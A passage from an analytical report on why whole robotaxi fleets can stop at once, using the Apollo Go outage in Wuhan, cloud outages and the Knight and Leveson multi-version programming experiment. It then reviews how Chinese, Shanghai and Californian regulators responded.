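Cloudflare had a similar gap. It released software in stages but could change its configuration across hundreds of data centres almost instantly, and such changes preceded its outages on 18 November and 5 December 2025 (InfoQ, 2026). The second outage affected about 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. A robotaxi company's configuration might include lists of closed roads, map corrections and how long a car may drive while out of contact. A mistake in any of these could stop cars, even though none is driving software in the narrow sense.

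A staged release catches a fault only if the fault appears while engineers are watching. The bug behind the CrowdStrike crash had been in the main software since February 2024. That version defined 21 inputs for one type of check but supplied only 20. In tests and in four earlier content updates, the setting for the missing input accepted any value, so the software never tried to read it. The July update was the first to make the software look for that input, and Windows crashed. Releasing the main software in stages had not exposed the bug in nearly five months. Releasing the July file in stages would have confined the crash to the first group of computers, and CrowdStrike has since started releasing such files that way.

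A local fallback, such as letting a car drive for a limited time without its back end, must last until the outage ends or the car is parked. During the AWS outage, some machines in Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, could not renew their login credentials when they expired. Automatic maintenance then tried to replace the machines, but the new ones failed to start, leaving some customers' databases unusable until the next day.

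### Separately written software

If identical software is a hidden layer, a company could have different teams write the software for different cells. Engineers call this N-version programming, although they normally run the versions side by side in one system and choose the output by vote. Its benefit depends on whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in an experiment published in 1986.

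In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests on all 27 programs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

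Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, more than one should have failed in about 126 of the million tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, and in two of them eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. People working separately made mistakes in the same places because some parts of the problem were harder than others.

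The published counts also show that diversity still helped considerably. An average program failed about 700 times in a million tests, while an average pair failed together about 13 times. If their failures had been independent, that number would have been about 0.4. Adding a second program therefore cut failures by a factor of more than 50, but an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a factor of nearly 2,000.

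These were short programs of at most 1,004 lines, written mostly by people with less than a year's work experience, and Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not apply to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. Testing cannot easily settle the matter for a particular fleet. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot confirm independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

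Cost used to be the main obstacle, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. Versions from the same model may contain the same mistakes, as the students' programs did, so a company should not assume they are independent.

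Using different software also cannot correct a bad rule in the specification. If Apollo Go's cars stopped in Wuhan because the specification required them to stop when they lost contact, a second program written to the same specification would have stopped its cars too.

### Have operators contained their faults?

The Wuhan outage stopped only part of the fleet, so the fault may have been contained, but nobody can tell without knowing how many cars were in service. Containing a fault in the vehicles is also not enough if they depend on the same people for help. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, described Waymo's trouble during the blackout as an "operational management failure". According to Tech Brew, there does not seem to be a widely adopted plan, in China or elsewhere, for all of a city's robotaxis going offline at once.

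Cloudflare shows that a company can improve its containment and explain publicly how it did so. After two outages in late 2025, it began its "Code Orange: Fail Small" programme, which required staged configuration changes with automatic reversal. On 20 February 2026, while the programme was still under way, a faulty change withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses from its network. Some customers restored their own service through a control panel, according to Cloudflare (2026). Despite having detailed records and a strong incentive, Cloudflare took months to complete the work that it says would have prevented the 2025 outages, finishing by spring 2026.

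No robotaxi company appears to have published anything comparable. The premise that operators contain faults poorly is therefore unproven for most companies, but there is little public evidence that they contain them well. A company could answer the criticism by publishing the largest number of its cars that one fault can stop and the tests behind that number.

### How far the argument extends

Simultaneous failure from a shared fault is an old problem in computing, although Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at University College London, spoke of "entirely new types of risk" after the Wuhan outage (BBC News, quoted in Jungco, 2026, *Baidu Robotaxi Failure Strands Riders in Wuhan*). The CrowdStrike and AWS outages fit most of the argument. Both began in a part that many customers shared, and their effects spread further than the number of failed machines would suggest.

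Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update affected less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were broad because many of those machines belonged to organisations that run critical services. The AWS fault was in Northern Virginia, but some customers could not log in to manage their systems in other regions. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, then blocked legitimate users because an account information system was returning invalid data. Customers could not open a support case for almost three hours.

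Existing differences between systems partly contained both failures, even if many customers had chosen their systems for other reasons. CrowdStrike's update did not affect Mac or Linux computers, and AWS customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still reach those copies.

The comparison between cloud computing and what it replaced is less clear than the one for taxis. When companies ran their own servers, those servers rarely all failed on the same day, but each company may have lost more hours a year than it does with a cloud provider. Neither outage report contains the data to decide this. Unlike a stopped robotaxi, a crashed computer also doesn't physically block others nearby, so most of the harm falls on people who depend on it directly or indirectly.

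Automated railways are closer to robotaxis because a stopped train does block the line. Knight and Leveson describe a system around Gothenburg in which Swedish State Railways used two separately written programs to control signals and points. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red. That is reasonable on a railway, where the signals also stop the trains behind. On an elevated ring road, a lorry behind a stopped taxi stops only if its driver brakes in time.

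## How regulators responded and how service returned

China first responded to the Wuhan outage by limiting how many robotaxis could be on the road. Its permanent rules, most of which are not yet in force, mainly govern individual cars. These rules can still help when many cars lose contact at once, because a car that can park itself after losing contact will not block the road. A measure helps against such an outage if it makes a simultaneous stop less likely, reduces the number of cars that stop, or gets them off the road sooner.

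### The suspension and the April meeting

Apollo Go stopped taking orders in Wuhan on 1 April. It is unclear whether the company chose to stop or the city told it to. The suspension ruled out a second mass stop while it lasted, but it did not repair whatever had failed. Any lasting benefit depends on what Baidu fixed during that time, and neither the company nor the city has published that information.

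Later in April, three national agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates vehicle manufacturers, met officials from the cities that had robotaxis or automated-driving pilots. According to Bloomberg's report of 29 April, carried by The Star as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, the regulators told local governments to carry out a full self-review and improve safety monitoring to prevent similar incidents. Bloomberg did not name its sources. Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's story but reported the order for self-inspections without attributing it to Bloomberg, so the order is better supported than the rest of the story.

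The self-reviews could have made another mass stop less likely if cities had asked each company which servers, networks and software its cars shared. But city transport officials can't easily test a company's servers, so they would have had to rely largely on its answers. No city appears to have published its review or its questions.

### The halt to new licences

Bloomberg reported on 29 April that China had stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 vehicles. The halt prevented companies from adding robotaxis to their fleets, starting new test projects or expanding to new cities. Bloomberg's sources did not know how long the halt would last, and the three ministries did not respond to requests for comment.

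Existing services could continue. Pony.ai said it was operating normally in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and WeRide said the same of its Chinese services, which covered more than 1,000 square kilometres. Pony.ai also said its preparations in Changsha and Hangzhou were on schedule. This may be consistent with a ban on new cities, because a company can map roads and hire staff before it has a licence, or Pony.ai may already have had the permits it needed.

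The licence halt probably happened, even though no ministry appears to have announced it. Huxiu cites reporting by Caixin that regulators ordered self-inspections and corrections across the industry after the outage, and that several robotaxi companies then expanded more slowly. A licence halt would cause slower expansion, but the companies might also have slowed down by choice.

The halt limited the size of a future mass stop. Suppose a company had planned to grow from 1,000 to 1,500 cars on the same back end. If harm grows with the square of the number of cars that stop, a failure of the larger fleet would do 2.25 times as much harm. The halt prevented that increase, but the cars already on the road kept the same servers, software and support staff, so a mass stop was just as likely as before and would have taken just as long to clear.

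The freeze was also blunt, because it applied to companies with different systems and none could earn an exemption by showing that its faults were contained. Regulators had frozen approvals before. According to Bloomberg, they did so for several months starting in late 2024, after people in Wuhan protested that year that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs.

### Permits resume in July

The halt lasted about three months. Some cities began issuing permits again, according to a Straits Times report cited in AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*. One of the first permits went to Momenta, a Chinese automated-driving company, for trials in Shenzhen. San Vicente (2026) reported the resumption on 23 July in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, and Tessier (2026) also covered Momenta's permit in *Robotaxis en Chine*.

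These reports may not be independent, since the later articles may all derive from the Straits Times story, which also relied on unnamed people. Momenta's permit is the most specific evidence, but it was for testing, so it does not show that cities were again letting companies expand their commercial fleets. It is also unclear whether the new permits came with conditions covering lost connections or mass stops.

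On 10 September, nine agencies issued a nationwide plan that aims for large-scale use of automated vehicles by 2030, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide that its author developed with several language models and tried to verify with experts in China. The limit on fleet size was therefore temporary. If fleets now grow, the protection it gave has to come from the design of the cars and the back end, or from the staff who support them.

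### Apollo Go's return to Wuhan

Apollo Go came back sooner in some other cities. Wang Tiemei reported that passengers saw its test cars in Dongguan and Shenzhen in late May. By late June, normal service had resumed in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen, but not in Nanjing, Hefei, Ezhou or Jiaxing.

The returning cars had large areas of blue-green paint and new cards showing passengers where to find the emergency door release and the escape hammer. The cards would have made little difference in Wuhan, where the doors opened and the danger was the traffic outside, though they could help someone get out of a damaged car.

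In June, the app still listed Wuhan as open, but anyone who tried to book was told that no cars were available. According to ifeng's retrospective, most of the cars were still under covers in out-of-the-way car parks on 9 July. On 3 August, ifeng reported that people could again book rides in three districts: the Wuhan Economic and Technological Development Zone, Caidian and Hanyang.

FintecDaily reported that users in the development zone completed trips, while users in Caidian could place an order but waited a long time without a car accepting it. Industry insiders described the return of service as small and tentative, on simpler roads away from the busiest commercial areas and main roads.

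In November, officials described what sounds like an earlier stage of the return to service. They told residents that Apollo Go was running road tests in the development zone to prepare for a phased return to commercial pilot service. Huxiu, which reported this reply on 27 November, also wrote that some areas had gradually resumed service after months of corrections.

The accounts are compatible if the August rides took place under permission for testing or demonstration, which Chinese cities commonly distinguish from full commercial service. A consultation draft of Shanghai's rules, for example, separates road tests, demonstration use, demonstration operation and commercial operation. A passenger could therefore have taken a ride in August even though Apollo Go had not regained its commercial status. Apollo Go's user terms, updated on 18 August, fit this explanation because they describe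 the technology as still in testing and verification. But the terms may apply in every city, so they are weak evidence about Wuhan.

Apollo Go may instead have offered rides in three districts in August and later withdrawn to one. A record of whether the August passengers paid, and under which permit, would help decide between these explanations. Either way, according to the latest reports, Wuhan had not returned to full commercial service by late November, eight months after the outage. Apollo Go kept expanding elsewhere, from a reported 28 cities in its second-quarter results to 30 by October.

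The limited return reduces the harm another outage could do, because fewer cars can stop and those that do are on quieter roads. But a small test might not reveal a fault that appears only when many cars connect at once. To test for that, Baidu would need to simulate a full fleet's load on its servers. It could also deliberately disconnect a group of cars, with safety drivers on board, to find out where they stop and how long they take to recover.

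The restriction is also hard to sustain commercially. Baidu reported in August 2025 that Apollo Go's income per car in Wuhan covered the car's direct running costs. Huxiu points out that this depended on dense demand and enough cars to keep waiting times short. Demand is much less dense on the outskirts, so Baidu has a strong incentive to return to the busy roads, where a mass stop does the most damage.

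### The mandatory national standard

On 30 July 2026, the Chinese government issued GB 44721-2026, the country's first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems. (A Level 3 car drives itself, but a person must take over when prompted.) The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027. It replaces a voluntary 2024 standard (Xiao and Ge, 2026, *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*).

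MIIT's February draft predates the outage. Drafters completed the approval version on 16 June, and the ministry accepted comments on it only until 24 June, according to LexisNexis China's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026). TechNode reports that the final text is now public. The most detailed published accounts of the rules on lost connections describe the approval version, so the final wording may differ.

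The approval draft allows Level 4 cars to use remote assistance, but they must not rely on it for the dynamic driving task. That task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching for hazards. An operator's staff may therefore advise the car, but the car must be able to drive safely if nobody answers.

This rule could affect Apollo Go's remote drivers. Smith suspected that one of them had rescued a car stuck between two streams of traffic. The remote driving was a convenience if the car could have reached a safe stop without it. Otherwise, the car was relying on a person to complete the driving task. An assessor would have to test what the car does when the remote driver fails to respond.

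According to Wang Tiemei, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, a car must use its own systems to respond reasonably, for example by stopping safely in a minimal risk condition. The rule would clearly exclude a car that depended on a server for steering and braking.

It is less clear whether the rule prohibits what happened in Wuhan. If the cars stopped because they lost contact, they may already have used their own systems to stop. An operator could argue that a controlled stop in the lane was a reasonable response. The rule might also allow a timer that stops a car when messages from the back end cease, because the car would still be driving itself.

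The strongest argument against that interpretation is the overall level of safety the standard requires. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, a car must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver, who would not stop in the fast lane of a ring road just because a phone lost its signal. The general instruction to respond with on-board systems will matter less than whether inspectors use this comparison to judge a car's response to a lost link.

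**The minimal risk condition.** Reports on the February draft give the clearest description of where a car should stop. If the driver of a Level 3 car did not respond, the draft would have required the car to carry out a strategy that could move it out of the way of traffic, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026). EVMagz adds that this could include changing lanes. Both reports concern a driver who fails to take over, so they do not settle what a Level 4 taxi should do on an elevated road when its connection fails.

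The approval draft also generally prevents a moving car from leaving automated driving mode unless it can switch safely to one of a few preset states, such as a safe stop. Wang Tiemei interprets this as preventing companies from handing difficult situations to passengers, traffic police or customer service. The rule does at least require the car to finish its manoeuvre, but a car that has already stopped in the lane could still need help from all three.

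To prove that a vehicle is safe, its manufacturer must have a safety-management system and a safety file documenting how it identified and dealt with risks. Inspectors review both and then test the vehicle. The tests can use tracks, public roads and simulation. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), the approval assessment includes the car's software, the conditions in which it can drive and its strategies for reaching a minimal risk condition.

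These requirements mainly concern a type of vehicle. An inspector can disconnect one car on a test track and watch it park, but that test would not show how many cars in Wuhan depend on the same server or how long a support team would need to recover 100 of them. The safety file could include those facts if assessors treat the back end as part of the system.

Even so, a strict rule on lost connections would do a lot to limit mass stops, though the server could fail just as often. If 100 cars lost contact and 95 of them left the road and parked, five would be stuck in traffic lanes. With the ten crews from the earlier example, those five would spend a total of 1.7 hours in the lanes, compared with 183 hours if all 100 stopped there.

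A faulty software release, by contrast, could disable the functions that the cars need to park. The approval process under the standard might catch such a fault, but a company can introduce another one later. China's separate standard on vehicle software updates requires a system for managing them, which could include releasing software to a few cars first. Its effect on the size of a mass stop depends on whether regulators require staged releases for maps and settings as well as driving software.

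New models must comply with the new safety standard from July 2027, but the approval draft gave existing approved models until 1 August 2028. If the final version keeps that date, some cars already in use could operate under the old requirements for 28 months after the Wuhan outage.

### The draft road traffic law

China's legislature first considered a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law on 25 August 2026. It published the draft three days later and accepted comments until 26 September. MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the draft as the country's first dedicated statutory framework for automated vehicles. The revision was still a draft on 21 November, so its provisions were not yet binding.

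Nine of its 170 articles, numbers 95 to 103, deal specifically with automated driving. The table covers those most relevant to a mass stop.

| Article | Main provision | Likely effect on a simultaneous stop |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | Vehicles must pass a test of compliance with traffic rules. Manufacturers must prevent automated driving from being switched on outside its design conditions | Mostly a single-vehicle rule |
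| 97 | The manufacturer or importer answers for traffic violations during automated driving | An indirect incentive to prevent stops |
| 98 | Police can obtain vehicle data after a crash, and manufacturers must cooperate | No immediate effect, but the data could help prevent a repeat |
| 101 | National agencies assess the risks of automated-driving functions and may order a suspension or recall | Could reduce both chance and size if the assessment covers shared systems |
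| 102 | Manufacturers must provide training, manuals and emergency videos | Might help people clear cars a little sooner |

Article 96 could inadvertently give a manufacturer a reason to stop every car that loses contact in an outage. If the manufacturer lists a working connection among a car's design operating conditions, all those cars would be outside the conditions at once. The law's instruction concerns switching the function on, so it need not force a moving car to stop, but the implementing rules should make that clear.

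Under Article 97, a manufacturer that blames a violation on something other than the automated-driving function has to prove it. That would be difficult after a lost-link stop because the driving system decided where the car stopped, even if a mobile operator caused the loss of contact. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) likewise reports that manufacturers or importers would be responsible for handling violations.

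The incentive may still be too weak to prevent mass stops. If each car that blocks a lane counts as one violation, 100 cars stopping on the same evening count the same as 100 separate stops over a year. The penalty per car would have to rise with the number of cars stopped together to reflect the greater harm. The company that runs the servers may also be different from the manufacturer that has to answer for the violation.

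Article 98 applies to crashes, so it might not give police the same access to data after a mass stop without collisions. Wuhan did have rear-end collisions, but a city should be able to investigate why a hundred taxis stopped even if nobody hits one. Article 1 of the draft law lists keeping traffic orderly and improving its flow among its purposes, alongside preventing accidents, which would justify wider access.

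Lawsuits may already offer another way to obtain such data. On 7 September the Supreme People's Court issued guidance under which courts may require manufacturers, operators and others to provide complete driving records when needed to determine the cause of a crash. A lawsuit over one of the Wuhan collisions could bring some of the missing evidence into court, but might not make it public.

Article 101 is the provision best suited to a shared fault. *Page-Aligned Guide to Automated-Driving Provisions* lists suspension, prohibition, recall and repair among the possible consequences of a joint risk assessment. If the agencies examined the back end, they could require a company to correct a weakness before it caused another outage, but they could miss the weakness if they assessed only how the car drives. They would also need to suspend a fleet carefully, because stopping every car immediately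 would cause the kind of outage the order was meant to prevent.

### Shanghai's rules on staffing and recovery

Shanghai's new rules deal more directly with how long it takes to clear stopped cars. The city published them on 3 November, with effect from 30 October. When a driverless test or demonstration car can no longer move, the company must send staff to it within 15 minutes. The company must also have one remote safety officer for each car, or at least one for every three if the city approves.

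Shanghai's minimum of one officer for every three cars is much stricter than Waymo's ratio of about one agent to 43 cars, although the jobs are not identical. For the 800 cars in the earlier blackout example, the rule would require 267 officers, about the number needed to prevent a lasting queue. A company that followed it could therefore handle an extreme surge in requests if all the officers were available to help and the connection worked.

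If the connection failed, additional remote officers could do little for the stopped cars, so the 15-minute rule would matter more. A company with ten crews, each taking 20 minutes per car, could send staff to only ten of 100 stopped cars in the first 15 minutes. If Shanghai applied the deadline to every car in a mass stop, the company would need roughly 100 crews, cars that rarely stopped in the road, or a smaller fleet. If the city exempted mass stops, the rule would be much weaker in the situations that most required it.

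The deadline applies only to sending staff, who could take an hour to arrive and clear the lane on a congested elevated road. The rules also require companies to suspend operations and report after certain serious crashes or events, which could prevent a repeat but would not help with cars that had already stopped.

*우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (2026), an article in the Korean newspaper ETNews, argues that safety standards are expanding from single vehicles to a city's whole traffic system. Shanghai's rules partly support that view because they require staff in proportion to the number of cars. The national standard supports it less. Shanghai's rules also do not apply in Wuhan, and a staffing ratio does not limit how many cars one server fault can stop.

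### California's rules

California focuses more on the people who have to deal with stalled cars. It sets deadlines for companies to answer first responders and for cars to leave closed emergency areas. These deadlines could shorten a blockage when the cars are still connected, but a company that had lost contact with its cars could not direct them to leave.

On remote operation, China and California differ most in what they treat as a failure. China's approval draft requires a Level 4 car to manage without remote help, whereas California's reporting rules count a car as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve or drive it. The Wuhan cars that staff had to move would meet California's definition, unlike most of the long stops in San Francisco's blackout.

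California's requirement to report simultaneous immobilisations gives regulators a record of shared failures that a count of single stalls would not show, although it does not prevent a mass stop. China could add the same requirement without waiting for its new traffic law. To help estimate the risk, the reports should include the number of cars in service, when each car stopped and for how long.

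Federal rules may go further. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) describes a US bill that would require emergency hotlines, coordination with emergency services, and geofencing, which keeps cars out of areas marked on a digital map. It would also set enforceable performance standards for operators. The bill followed a warning from the national vehicle-safety regulator that driverless cars had interfered with emergency operations. Geofencing could keep more cars from entering a blocked area, but a car that had lost its connection could receive a new boundary only through another channel.
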